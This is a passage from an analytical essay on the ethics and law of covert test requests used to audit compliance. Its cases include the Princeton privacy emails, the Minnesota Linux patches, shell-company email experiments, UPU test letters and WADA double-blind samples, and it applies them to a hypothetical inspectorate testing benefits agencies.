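Other harms build up more slowly. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) point out in *Incentivized Resume Rating* that if fictitious résumés differ from real ones in some regular way, employers may grow wary of every résumé that looks like them, which hurts real job seekers and spoils later studies. They cite a count of 90 résumé studies of labor-market discrimination between 2005 and 2016, many of them on the same job boards. Benefits officials could become suspicious in the same way. If they find out that inspectors submit test claims with a wrongly ticked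 box, they may distrust a real wheelchair user who makes that mistake instead of phoning to help.

Probes can also harm the officials who answer them. The inspectorate's results might show that one official overlooks attached letters three times as often as her colleagues, and her managers might use that against her. Deleting the officials' names would prevent this, but the inspectorate needs to know which replies came from the same official to see whether grant rates differ between officials. It could instead replace the names with codes before anyone analyzes the replies.

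### The Princeton privacy emails

In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University studied how websites handle requests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Both laws let people ask what data a company holds about them.

According to the study's page at Princeton University, a program searched each website for an address that takes privacy requests and estimated how likely the address was to be right. If the estimate was low, the program sent nothing. If it was higher, the program sent questions that openly described the study. At the highest level, it could send several emails that appeared to come from ordinary users. One version of the open email, dated 14 December (Princeton University, 2021), asked whether the website implemented either law and, if not, why.

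The disguised emails caused the trouble. The owner of a small hobby website describes one in *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*. The email asked about his site's compliance with the California law and demanded an answer "without undue delay and at most within 45 days", citing a section of the state's civil code. He thought the sender was gathering material for a lawsuit. The California law covers only businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably didn't require him to answer. His site had never ranked higher than about 350,000th on the list of popular websites the researchers sampled from.

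He complained to both universities. Jeff Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, objected publicly that many businesses would have to pay outside lawyers to prepare an answer, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021), mentions anecdotal evidence that several recipients did consult lawyers. The firm also warns that organizations that get used to ignoring deceptive requests may start to ignore real ones.

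The researchers stopped sending emails on 15 December. Three days later the study's leader, Jonathan Mayer, apologized and took responsibility. The team still planned to publish its results then, but on 21 December it promised to delete every reply, and it did so on 31 December. It also wrote to recipients telling them to disregard the earlier email. Website owners had lost time, and in some cases apparently money, to a study that produced no findings. Deleting the replies also prevented the team from comparing how websites answer open and disguised questions, although the program had not assigned the two versions at random.

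Princeton's ethics board had reviewed the plan in advance and decided it was not research on human subjects, because it concerned websites' policies and did not ask for personal information. That reasoning leaves out the person who opens the email. An inspectorate would have even less excuse for leaving that person out, since it wants to know what individual officials do.

The hobbyist thought the subject important and the researchers well-meaning, but he objected to an invented person sending what read like a legal threat. He also doubted the data, since many websites had probably written a privacy policy only because of the email. A benefits agency could likewise respond to a strange claim by drafting a rule it would otherwise never have had, and an inspectorate that sent the claim would then have changed the practice it meant to measure.

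### The flawed Linux patches

Linux runs most of the world's servers. Maintainers review every proposed change, or patch, to its core, the kernel. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw past the maintainers.

Wu and Lu (2020) describe the experiment in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They looked for places in the code where a vulnerability lacked only one condition, and for minor bugs nearby. Then they wrote three patches, each under five lines long, that fixed a minor bug but added the missing condition. They emailed these to the maintainers in August 2020. They planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer said a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply it, and supply a correct version. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, notes that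 the researchers sent the patches under false identities.

None of the flawed patches entered the kernel, but accounts differ on how well the reviewers did. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, later said that the developers had caught the patches, while Wu and Lu's procedure assumed that a maintainer would approve a patch before they stepped in. Three patches are too few to measure review quality.

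The researchers did not consult their university's ethics board until a summary of the paper caused an outcry on Twitter. The board then decided, as Princeton's did, that the work was not research on humans. Wu and Lu admitted wasting maintainers' time and said they had found no better way to run the study. Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki later wrote in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout.

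The dispute escalated in April 2021, when the same research group sent in new, poor-quality patches. Kroah-Hartman took them for another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware, and he announced a ban on contributions from the whole university. Maintainers were to reject anything from a university address unless they could establish that it was a valid fix, according to TechSpot's *Linux Foundation drops the ban-hammer on University of Minnesota* (2021).

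He was wrong about the new patches. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the group submitted them in good faith. Only four patches, one of them valid, belonged to the experiment. But the deception had cast suspicion on everyone with a university email address, and developers had to recheck about 190 older patches from the university. A reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counts 85 developers whom the board thanked for this work.

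The researchers apologized on 24 April and withdrew their paper two days later, although a leading security conference had accepted it. In their letter, Wu and Lu (2021) explained that they did not want to benefit from an improper study or have others copy it. By September, the university had asked how to resume its work on Linux, and Kroah-Hartman had put it in touch with a developer who would guide it (LWN's *Looking back at the UMN episode*). Kroah-Hartman also apologized for yelling at the researchers.

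### When is deception defensible?

The Minnesota researchers' reason for secrecy would also apply to an inspectorate, because an agency that knew a claim was a test could pass it to an official instead of processing it automatically. A short, harmless, disguised request may be the only way to see what the agency normally does.

Whether a test is justified also depends on how much official time it takes relative to its likely benefit. If software decides 10% of an agency's 30,000 monthly refusals, it affects 3,000 people a month, and a good probe could expose this using about 24 hours of officials' time, which seems easy to justify. Looking for a 1% automation rate with an error-prone probe could occupy twelve officials for months, and no plausible benefit to claimants would make up for the delay.

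Critics reply that the people tested have not consented. One of the researchers who complained about the Minnesota paper, commenting on LWN, counts wasted time as harm. He would allow research without consent only if asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the research, that purpose serves an overriding public interest, and an independent committee supervises the work closely. Another commenter compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Someone replied that senior managers authorize those exercises and that employees usually accept monitoring when they take the job.

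Consent from someone above the people tested is a reasonable compromise. Wu and Lu concluded that they should have asked the community's leaders to approve their goals and methods beforehand. The DNA laboratories in Peterson and Gaensslen's trial similarly agreed that they might receive a disguised case, without telling their analysts when. But the head of a benefits agency may be the person hiding the automation, so the inspectorate would need the state's consent as well as the agency's. Officials should also learn, when they start the job, that some claims may be tests. This general warning doesn't reveal which claims to treat carefully.

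Covert testing is harder to justify if an inspectorate can get the same evidence openly. If an agreement gives inspectors access to logs and staff, they should have to explain why that access is not enough before they invent a claimant. Reviewers at NeurIPS raised a related worry, that a hidden trap damages the trust an institution depends on.

The two failed studies also suggest practical limits. Probes should not include legal threats or false deadlines, and they should go only to organizations that the rule covers. The inspectorate should cap the number it sends to any office and answer questions quickly. It could also pay agencies for their time, which at $50 an hour would come to $1,200 for 24 hours of work. It could pay each agency a yearly sum without saying which claims it was for.

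### Testing without deception

Kessler and colleagues developed a way to study employers without lying to them. They invited companies that recruit at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 résumés they knew were hypothetical. The résumés combined real students' jobs and skills with randomly varied grades, majors, experience, names and other details. Employers rated from 1 to 10 how much they would like to hire each candidate and how likely the candidate would be to accept.

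Each employer's only reward was the résumés of ten real students, selected to match its ratings. This gave employers a reason to answer honestly, because careless ratings would bring them unsuitable students. The task took a median of about 30 minutes.

The ratings give more detail than a callback, which is only a yes or no and may also depend on whether the employer expects the applicant to accept. Employers valued high grades and prestigious internships but did not appear to value summer jobs such as waiting tables. On average, they rated women and minority candidates no higher or lower than others, but there was some evidence that those hiring in science and engineering discriminated against white women and minority men.

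The method needs careful preparation. When the researchers tried it at the University of Pittsburgh, employers immediately ruled out a large share of the résumés because the majors were wrong, which made the results less clear. Kessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are not part of real hiring and that employers might read hypothetical résumés less carefully.

The problem is bigger for an inspectorate looking for a concealed breach, because an agency that secretly lets software refuse claims can decline the invitation, or accept it and have officials decide all 40 hypothetical claims. The exercise would show how its officials judge claims when asked to, but not whether they normally decide claims themselves.

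The method could still improve the disguised tests. An inspectorate needs to know how often officials overlook a consultant's letter and how they split on borderline claims. To find out, the inspectorate could ask officials from many agencies to decide hypothetical claims, and offer each an anonymous comparison with their colleagues in return. It would then need to disguise only the tests of an agency's real practice.

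### Who can sue over a test in the United States?

In the United States, a tester can be a victim of the violation she is testing for. The Supreme Court case *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) involved a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, who asked a Virginia real-estate company about apartments. According to the lawsuit, the company told her that none were available but told a white tester that some were.

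To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a personal injury. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. According to the Court's syllabus on Justia, a tester who is told an unlawful lie has suffered the injury that the law was meant to prevent. The text of *Havens Realty Corporation v. Coleman* on vLex adds that this holds even if Coleman expected a lie and did not intend to rent. The white tester could not sue on that ground, having been told the truth.

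Lower courts have applied the same idea to jobs. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let two Black women who had posed as applicants sue under the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act.

The Supreme Court has since become stricter about injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), it held that a plaintiff whose legal right was violated must also show concrete harm. Courts then disagreed about whether testers can sue when they only visit hotel websites and find that information for disabled guests is missing. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but dismissed the case as moot in December 2023 after the tester dropped her lawsuits. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court held that an organization cannot acquire standing just by spending money to oppose something, and it declined to extend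 the part of *Havens* that had let a fair-housing group sue. Testers who were lied to directly still have the strongest case for standing.

These rulings would matter to a private group that wanted to enforce a delegation limit. If the law gave everyone a right to be told truthfully who decided their claim, a tester who got a machine's refusal under an official's name could argue that she was in Coleman's position. If only people entitled to the benefit had that right, an invented claimant would not have it, and the tester probably wouldn't either. A public inspectorate wouldn't need this kind of standing if its statute let it act on what it found.

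### False statements and computer access

A disguised request to a US government agency can be a crime even if the tester wants no money. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A fictitious disability claim consists mostly of such statements, and the section has no exception for researchers or journalists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which used invented applicants to test the health-insurance marketplace, had a mandate from Congress to investigate federal programs. A university team using the same method would not have that protection. Correspondence audits of private employers and landlords avoid this problem.

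Testers also used to worry about computer law, because many websites forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination, using fictitious profiles and job advertisements, feared prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that breaking a website's terms does not in itself violate this part of the act.

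The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money. The Court decided that he had not exceeded authorized access, because his login gave him access to the database, whatever his motive. It did not decide whether a contract or policy could close off part of a computer, or whether only a technical barrier could. In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken the terms of a hiring, housing or rental website by creating a fictional account. A later administration could change that policy, and a website's owner might still sue for breach of contract.

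Text that only a machine will read could also violate the same act, which forbids knowingly sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorization. The act defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data. A hidden sentence that makes an agency's software record a full recovery has arguably corrupted the file, though a planted phrase that merely turns up in a letter seems harmless. The courts do not appear to have decided this, so a US tester would be safer using a wrongly ticked box and a visible letter that contradicts it.

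### Cover identities in EU law

Article 9 of EU Regulation 2017/2394, on cooperation between consumer-protection authorities, requires member states to give these authorities the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary, to detect infringements and obtain evidence. The regulation covers cross-border breaches of a list of EU consumer laws.

This power might help an authority test banks, but it would not help the inspectorate in the invented agreement, because a disability benefit isn't something a consumer buys. From 20 November 2026, under the EU's new consumer-credit directive, people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can ask for human intervention. An authority could in principle apply for a loan under an invented name, make that request and study the reply.

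Regulation 2019/1020, on market surveillance, has a matching power for products. Article 14 lets authorities acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends this to AI systems by treating them as products under the regulation, and lets authorities use the sampling power remotely.

The AI Act lets market-surveillance authorities obtain a system under a false identity, but this power does not cover posing as a member of the public whose claim the system handles. An authority could pretend to be a regional benefits office and buy claims software from its supplier, then measure the sensitivity of its probes on the same product that an agency uses. Sending fictitious claims to the agency itself is much harder to fit within the wording, since the agency issues decisions, not software.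 The inspectorate would need national legislation for that.

The AI Act also doesn't require a named official to make the decision to refuse a benefit. It classifies software that evaluates people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and requires that humans be able to oversee such systems effectively. Agencies will have to assign competent staff to oversee them and tell claimants when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Under the July 2026 amendments, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

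A narrower duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If an automated chat service in the EU answers the question "are you an AI?" by insisting that it is a person, its provider has probably broken the rule. But the duty doesn't extend to disclosing who decided a claim, and a refusal letter isn't obviously a direct interaction.

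The same article could apply to an inspectorate that uses AI agents as testers. An agent that poses as a claimant and answers an official's follow-up questions is an AI system interacting directly with a person. The article exempts systems that the law authorizes to detect or investigate crimes, but breaching a delegation limit may not be a crime. The inspectorate could have a person write those replies, or ask lawmakers for an exception.

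### Researchers, journalists and private parties

EU law contains no general permission for researchers to send fictitious requests. Whether they may do so depends on national law, and the GDPR applies to the replies, since a letter signed by an official contains personal data. Forging supporting documents is riskier than inventing a story. German law, for example, punishes anyone who produces a counterfeit document to deceive others in legal dealings, even if they don't want money. A convincing forged letter in a real hospital's name could therefore get a researcher into more trouble than the invented claim it supports.

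France explicitly accepts some evidence from private testers. Since 2006, its penal code has treated discrimination as an offense even when the victim asked for a service, a job or a home only to prove that discrimination was taking place. The result is much the same as in *Havens*, but under criminal law.

The right to freedom of expression gives journalists some protection. In *Haldimann and Others v. Switzerland* (2015), a Swiss television reporter posed as a customer and filmed an insurance broker with a hidden camera. The Swiss courts fined the journalists responsible. The European Court of Human Rights found that the convictions violated the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the program criticized the way brokers did business and disguised the broker's face and voice.

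American courts distinguish between posing as a customer and posing as an employee. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1995), an appeals court found no trespass when a television network sent test patients with hidden cameras to eye clinics that were open to anyone. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), two reporters for another network investigation used false résumés to get jobs in supermarkets. The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict but found the reporters liable for trespass and disloyalty to their employer, with damages totaling two dollars.

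| Tester | United States | European Union and its member states |
|---|---|---|
| Public inspectors | May test within a legal mandate, as GAO does for federal programs | Consumer authorities may make test purchases under a cover identity (Regulation 2017/2394); market-surveillance authorities may acquire AI systems that way (Regulation 2019/1020 and the AI Act); false benefits claims would need national authority |
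| Researchers | May generally write to private organizations under invented names; no exemption from the law on false statements to federal agencies | No EU-wide permission; national law, ethics boards and the GDPR set the limits |
| Journalists | May pose as customers where the public is welcome (*Desnick*); risk liability if they take jobs under false pretenses (*Food Lion*) | Freedom of expression can protect undercover reporting in the public interest (*Haldimann*) |
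| Private parties | May sue if they receive an unlawful lie about housing (*Havens*), and in some courts over jobs (*Kyles*) | Depends on the country; French criminal law counts discrimination against testers as an offense |

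## Have test requests been used to check international rules?

An inspectorate that tested benefits agencies in twenty countries would have to deal with twenty sets of national law. Even so, researchers and international bodies have sent test requests to well over a hundred countries to check whether organizations there follow an international rule. None of these rules was a delegation limit, but they worked much like the invented agreement, in that states made a promise that firms, postal operators or laboratories had to keep.

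In two of the four cases below, academics tested organizations without asking them. In the other two, the organizations had accepted the tests in advance and could lose money or their accreditation because of the results.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company makes and sells nothing, but it can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody can trace its owner, it is useful for hiding stolen money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets the rules against money laundering, therefore requires governments to be able to find the real owner of every company. Firms that set up companies for customers are supposed to check their customers' identities.

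In *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow international rules on identifying customers. They invented 21 customers who wanted a company without revealing who owned it. They sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in about 180 countries and recorded whether each firm offered a company and which identity documents it asked for. A firm that followed the rules would ask for a certified copy of a photo identity document.

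In *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), 48.2% of replies did not require certified documents, and 22.1% did not require any photo identification. Firms in tax havens did much better than firms in rich countries at requiring identification, and firms in poor countries sometimes did better as well. Only 9 of the 1,722 US firms asked for proper identification. Findley and colleagues attribute the tax havens' good results to international pressure on them since the late 1990s.

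The customers' stories varied at random. In the baseline email, the customer came from a wealthy minor power with little corruption. Other customers mentioned the FATF's rules, offered to pay extra for confidentiality, or came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

| Email | Sent | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for uncertified ID | Asked for no photo ID |
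|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, firms outside the US | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Mentions the FATF's rules | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Suggests a link to terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Baseline, firms in the US | 829 | 72.6% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

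(The US row falls slightly short of 100% in the published figures.)

Telling firms about the rule made no significant difference. The effect of the terrorism story depends on how one counts firms that didn't reply. It lowered the share of firms that asked for no photo identification, but it also lowered the share that asked for certified documents, because fewer firms replied. Among firms that replied, the share asking for certified documents rose slightly, from 34% to 37%. That may be why the project's summaries disagree. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that the terrorism story improved compliance, while Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* reports fewer offers of anonymous companies but also lower compliance.

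A firm that doesn't respond to a suspicious email may be careful, or it may never have opened the email. An inspectorate would face the same ambiguity if an agency never answered a test claim, so it should decide how to count non-responses before it sends any claims.

The experiment ended with the email exchange, so a firm that offered a company without asking for documents might still have asked for them before taking the money. The figures may therefore overstate how easy it is to get an anonymous company.

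### Did official reviews see the same thing?

The FATF also grades countries on how well they follow its rules, using questionnaires, visits and discussions among its members. These reviews had already found widespread problems, so the high overall rate of non-compliance was not very surprising. But a country's grade was a poor predictor of what its firms would do.

Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the grades with how 1,639 firms in 176 countries handled 2,161 of the requests. A country's grade on the rules for checking customers' identities explained almost none of the variation in firms' behavior. Its grade on the rule that governments must be able to find a company's real owner helped to predict firms' behavior, but explained less than 4% of the variation.

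Some of this weakness is to be expected, because firms in the same country differ and even a perfect national grade could not predict each firm's reply. The grades also largely assessed countries' laws, while the emails tested what firms did. Still, grades that measured practice well should have explained more than 4%.

The result is relevant to agreements such as the one on passenger name records, whose reviewers relied on documents, visits and conversations with staff. These methods can show that a state has the right law and that officials know about it. Sending 2,161 emails was a more direct test than the official reviews of whether the people who handle ordinary requests apply that law.

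Lack of knowledge of the law may be part of the problem. In a later survey, only 30% of company-formation firms had received a briefing on the relevant international rules. Yet emails that mentioned international law changed behavior mainly in tax havens and had little effect elsewhere. Allred and colleagues had registered their plan to compare types of country before the experiment, so they did not choose this comparison after seeing the results.

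### Real companies that ask for bank accounts

The same researchers then turned to banks, which also have to know who owns the companies that bank with them. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) describes a design that avoids some of the deception in the first experiment. The researchers planned to register real shell companies instead of inventing customers. Some companies would be in countries with a reputation for corruption and others in countries without one. The researchers would assign the companies at random to thousands of banks and email each bank to ask for an account.

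The companies would be real and the researchers would actually want the accounts, so they describe this part as free of active deception. The banks would still not know they were in a study. In another part, the researchers planned to reach banks through company-formation firms, sometimes under aliases. They promised to delete the names of banks and their employees from the data.

Besides exchanging emails, the researchers planned to open some of the accounts, wire money between them, and have someone with a career in fighting white-collar crime make requests in person in seven financial centers. They also planned to survey the same banks under their own names and with informed consent. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how closely what banks say they do matches what they do, much as comparing announced and disguised claims would for a benefits agency.

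This is a plan from January 2020 and gives no results. Its idea of using real applicants could still help an inspectorate, which could ask people with disabilities to file real claims and pass on the replies. This would avoid forged medical letters and false statements. The inspectorate would have less control over the tests, because it couldn't add a wrongly ticked box to a truthful claim. It would also have to make sure volunteers didn't lose a benefit they were entitled to.

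### Letters to businesses that don't exist

International postal rules require countries to send back letters they can't deliver. Alberto Chong, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer used this rule to measure how well governments work, in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014). They mailed ten letters to nonexistent businesses in each of 159 countries, with a return address in the United States, and waited for them to come back.

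About 60% of the 1,590 letters came back, after more than six months on average. All ten letters came back from 21 countries, and none came back from 16. The economists concluded that both technology and management quality affect how efficient a government is.

The test was cheap and easy to repeat, and the correct response was the same everywhere. It took very little of anyone's time, since handling wrongly addressed letters is an ordinary part of a postal worker's job, and it needed no elaborate cover story.

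Ten letters are enough to compare large groups of countries but not to grade one country precisely. If a postal service returns 74% of such letters, there is about a 5% chance that all ten will come back. If it returns 26%, there is about a 5% chance that none will. The sender also can't tell who lost a missing letter. The destination country may have thrown it away, or it may have disappeared on the way there or back.

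### Tagged letters and the payments that depend on them

The postal operator that sends a letter abroad pays the one that delivers it. These payments are called terminal dues, and the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, sets the rules for them. Part of the payment depends on how well the delivering operator performs, which the UPU measures with test letters.

In the UPU's measurement program, the Global Monitoring System, panellists send each other test letters containing a small radio tag. The panellists are anonymous volunteers or recruits with no connection to the postal operators. Antennas in the postal buildings read the tag as the letter passes, which shows how long the operator took. Operators know that test letters are in the mail, but not who sends them.

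Countries that choose to join the monitoring apply to the UPU, which can arrange funding for those that need it, and the postal operator appoints a manager from its own staff. Article 31-109 of the regulations under the UPU's Convention defines the link between measured quality and payment. The International Post Corporation (IPC), an association of postal operators, runs a second system that the UPU accepts for the same purpose. IPC started it in 1994 with 18 operators and now measures letters for 36, though only some of them use the results for UPU payments. Outside contractors recruit and manage its panel.

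An operator that takes part could still cheat in principle. The antennas stand in its own buildings, so it could use the tags to find the test letters and speed them up. An inspectorate that relied on an agency's own computers to record a probe's arrival would have a similar weakness.

The technical rules require an outside audit every year, and the UPU uses its results to calculate the payments. The accounting firm PwC has done this work for several years. It checks samples of the calculations, the production of test letters, the management of the panel and the tag readers. PwC says its work is not an audit under international auditing standards and gives no formal assurance, so its reports are weaker evidence than the word "audit" suggests.

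The system also has a procedure for force majeure, meaning events beyond an operator's control, such as a natural disaster. The operator has to notify the UPU, and a committee decides whether to remove the affected letters from the measurement. PwC's *UPU-Agreed Measurement Systems External Audit 2020* (2021) explains that operators filed so many requests during the pandemic that removing the letters could have left too few for an accurate result. The UPU council responsible for postal operations therefore allowed older data to fill the gap under certain conditions.

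### The test letters that did not arrive

In 2018, a large part of the test mail disappeared. According to PwC's *UPU-Agreed Measurement Systems External Audit 2018* (2019), none of the test letters that panellists posted on the affected routes from June to October reached the destination countries. In November, 12 of 1,178 arrived, and in December, 33 of 1,141 did.

The problem affected IPC's system, but PwC found no similar pattern in the UPU's. The letters had been prepared correctly, and there was no sign that the panellists had failed to post them, so PwC did not treat the losses as a breach of the technical rules. It still gave the problem its highest significance rating, because it left the receiving countries' scores based on too few letters. The managers of both systems did not know the cause.

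PwC's later audits show how long it took to deal with the problem:

| Audit year | What PwC reported |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A UPU expert team was tracking pilot letters from the panellist to the office that sends mail abroad. Some had arrived in several of the 14 pilot countries, but the team had reached no conclusion. |
| 2020 | The team was working with IPC and China Post. It had identified some issues and made recommendations, but the pandemic had slowed the work. PwC lowered the significance to medium. |
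| 2022 | A pilot had analyzed the causes, and the UPU had urged operators to use a different kind of tag. From August to November, the average number of valid letters from China was almost as high as from other places. |
| 2024 | PwC had no findings left open from the previous year. |

None of this establishes who or what was responsible. The UPU's advice to change tags shows what it thought would help, but doesn't prove what happened to the letters in 2018. China Post's part in the investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing either.

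The missing letters also affected payments. After PwC finished its 2018 audit, the UPU council adopted a new way to weight results when too few valid letters arrive, and applied it to the 2018 results. PwC's *UPU-Agreed Measurement Systems External Audit 2019* (2020) found that the calculations followed the council's decision. However, the parties had changed the scoring after seeing the data. An inspectorate should set a rule for missing probes before testing starts, since any rule that states choose later will help some of them and hurt others.

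The investigation used so many tags that the UPU's system ran short, and some ordinary test letters went out without tags and didn't count.

Valid letters ran short again in early 2022. PwC's *UPU-agreed measurement systems External audit 2022* (2023) found that 13 of the 15 countries in IPC's part of the system had received less than 85% of the planned number. This time, the contractor managing the panel was performing much worse than before. PwC could not name a single cause, but suggested that world events had made panellists harder to keep, and that a new statistical design and a change of data system might have contributed.

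PwC's *UPU-agreed measurement systems External audit 2024* (2025) found that in 2024, antennas recorded the arrival of 80.2% of the letters that reached their destination in IPC's part of the system, and 86.3% in the UPU's own part. PwC thought some letters were probably not passing the antennas. If the unread letters were slower than the others, the operator's score would look better than it should. Overall, the system still reached about 95% of its target for valid letters.

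The problem persisted a year later. PwC's *UPU-agreed measurement systems External audit 2025* (2026) reports in its summary that 11 countries fell below 60% of their target, up from three, but its detailed analysis, which leaves out some countries with unresolved technical problems, lists only three.

PwC also noticed that many test letters arrived in bundles, although panellists had posted them separately. In some countries, as many as 42% of the test letters in the 2022 sample were bundled. Like probes that reach the same official, letters in one bundle are not independent, because they share the same delays. The technical rules allow bundled letters to be removed, and an operator can request a check. PwC advised the UPU to reconsider the rule, because applying it strictly could remove a large share of the sample.

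### Athletes' samples that came from no athlete

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits the laboratories that test athletes' urine and blood for banned substances. It also sends them test samples, which it uses to decide whether they keep their accreditation. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) describes two main kinds. Each year, a laboratory gets three rounds of five blind samples, which it knows are tests, and five double-blind samples, which look the same as athletes' samples.

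Anti-doping organizations, which collect real samples from athletes, add WADA's double-blind samples to their own deliveries and record everyone who handles them, according to AIMS, an alliance of sports federations. A benefits inspectorate could do something similar through a body that already submits real claims, such as a hospital or a charity. The agency would then be familiar with the sender's address and habits.

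WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* sets the penalties, and a new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA's expert group must recommend restricting or suspending a laboratory that, within twelve months of test samples, wrongly reports a banned substance twice or misses one three times. The errors must have unrelated causes. Wrong results on athletes' samples count toward slightly higher limits. After repeated failures, WADA can revoke the accreditation. The laboratory can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and the standard allows re-accreditation after a revocation.

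One broken instrument can spoil several samples, so WADA asks the laboratory to investigate the cause before it counts the errors separately. An inspectorate that sees only an agency's letters would need the agency's cooperation to trace several errors to one careless official.

Five disguised samples a year are a small test. A laboratory that gets 10% of disguised samples wrong on average would have a 41% chance of making at least one error in a year and only an 8% chance of making two or more. WADA gets more evidence by combining these samples with the blind ones and with errors in routine work. It can also have another laboratory analyze stored samples from real athletes, which is like reopening finished disability claims. During a major event such as the Olympics, it can add double-blind samples, which the laboratory must analyze correctly to continue testing.

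The scoring may also be too lenient. For measurements of quantity, WADA scores each laboratory's result by dividing its distance from the target by an allowed spread. A score of 3 or more in either direction is a bad result. None of the 1,350 results in the first round of 2023 was that bad. If the allowed spread matched the laboratories' real scatter, about 0.27% of results, or three or four, should have been that far off by chance. Meija and Barroso take the absence of such results as a sign that the method is conservative. In an example with a steroid, their new statistical model found four laboratories with a significant bias, only two of which the usual analysis flagged. Meija, Possolo and colleagues later published the model in a journal as *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* (2024).

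Laboratories must accept these tests to be accredited, but they have objected to some of the rules. In comments collected in WADA's *ISL comments March 2019* (2019), their professional association named the sections on test samples and on how WADA evaluates the results as one of its two main concerns. It asked for fundamental changes to those sections but did not ask WADA to abolish the tests.

Double-blind samples can show that a laboratory gets ordinary samples right, but not that it treats every athlete's sample honestly. An investigation for WADA by the law professor Richard McLaren concluded in 2016 that Moscow's laboratory had reported positive samples as negative when Russia's sports ministry wanted to protect the athlete. The ministry would have no reason to protect the fictitious athlete behind a double-blind sample, so such a laboratory could still report that sample correctly.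 Similarly, an agency might let software decide only the claims of people it expects not to complain, and an inspectorate could miss this if its test requests didn't resemble those people's claims.

### What did consent change?

| Case | Who agreed to the tests | Who knew which requests were tests | What the results led to | What the tests could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous companies | Nobody asked the firms | The researchers | Published findings, but no penalties from the researchers | Why firms did not reply, and whether they would have asked for documents later |
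| Undeliverable letters | Nobody asked the postal services | The researchers | A published comparison of countries | Where a missing letter went astray |
| Postal monitoring | Countries that chose to join | The organizers, their contractors and the panellists | Higher or lower payments between operators | Where a letter disappeared if no antenna had read it, and how operators outside the system perform |
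| Doping laboratories | Laboratories that wanted accreditation | WADA and the organization that delivered the sample | Restriction, suspension or loss of accreditation | Dishonest treatment of particular athletes |

The academics could reach almost every country because they didn't need anyone's consent. The UPU has 192 member countries, but only 74 postal operators took part in its payment-linked monitoring in 2025. If operators that expect to do badly stay out, the average result will look better than the true average for all operators. An agreement on benefits agencies that left test requests optional could have the same problem.

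Testers could act on their results when the organizations had agreed to be tested. WADA can take away a laboratory's accreditation because the laboratory accepted its rules, which include a right of appeal. Findley and colleagues could report that almost no US firms followed the rules, but they had no power to penalize them. Consent also helped when something went wrong. The UPU's experts could work with IPC and China Post for years, while Chong and his co-authors had no way to find out what happened to their missing letters.

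The organizations that accepted the tests did not need to know which requests were tests. A postal operator that knows it is being monitored but can't identify the test letters still has to deliver all its mail on time.

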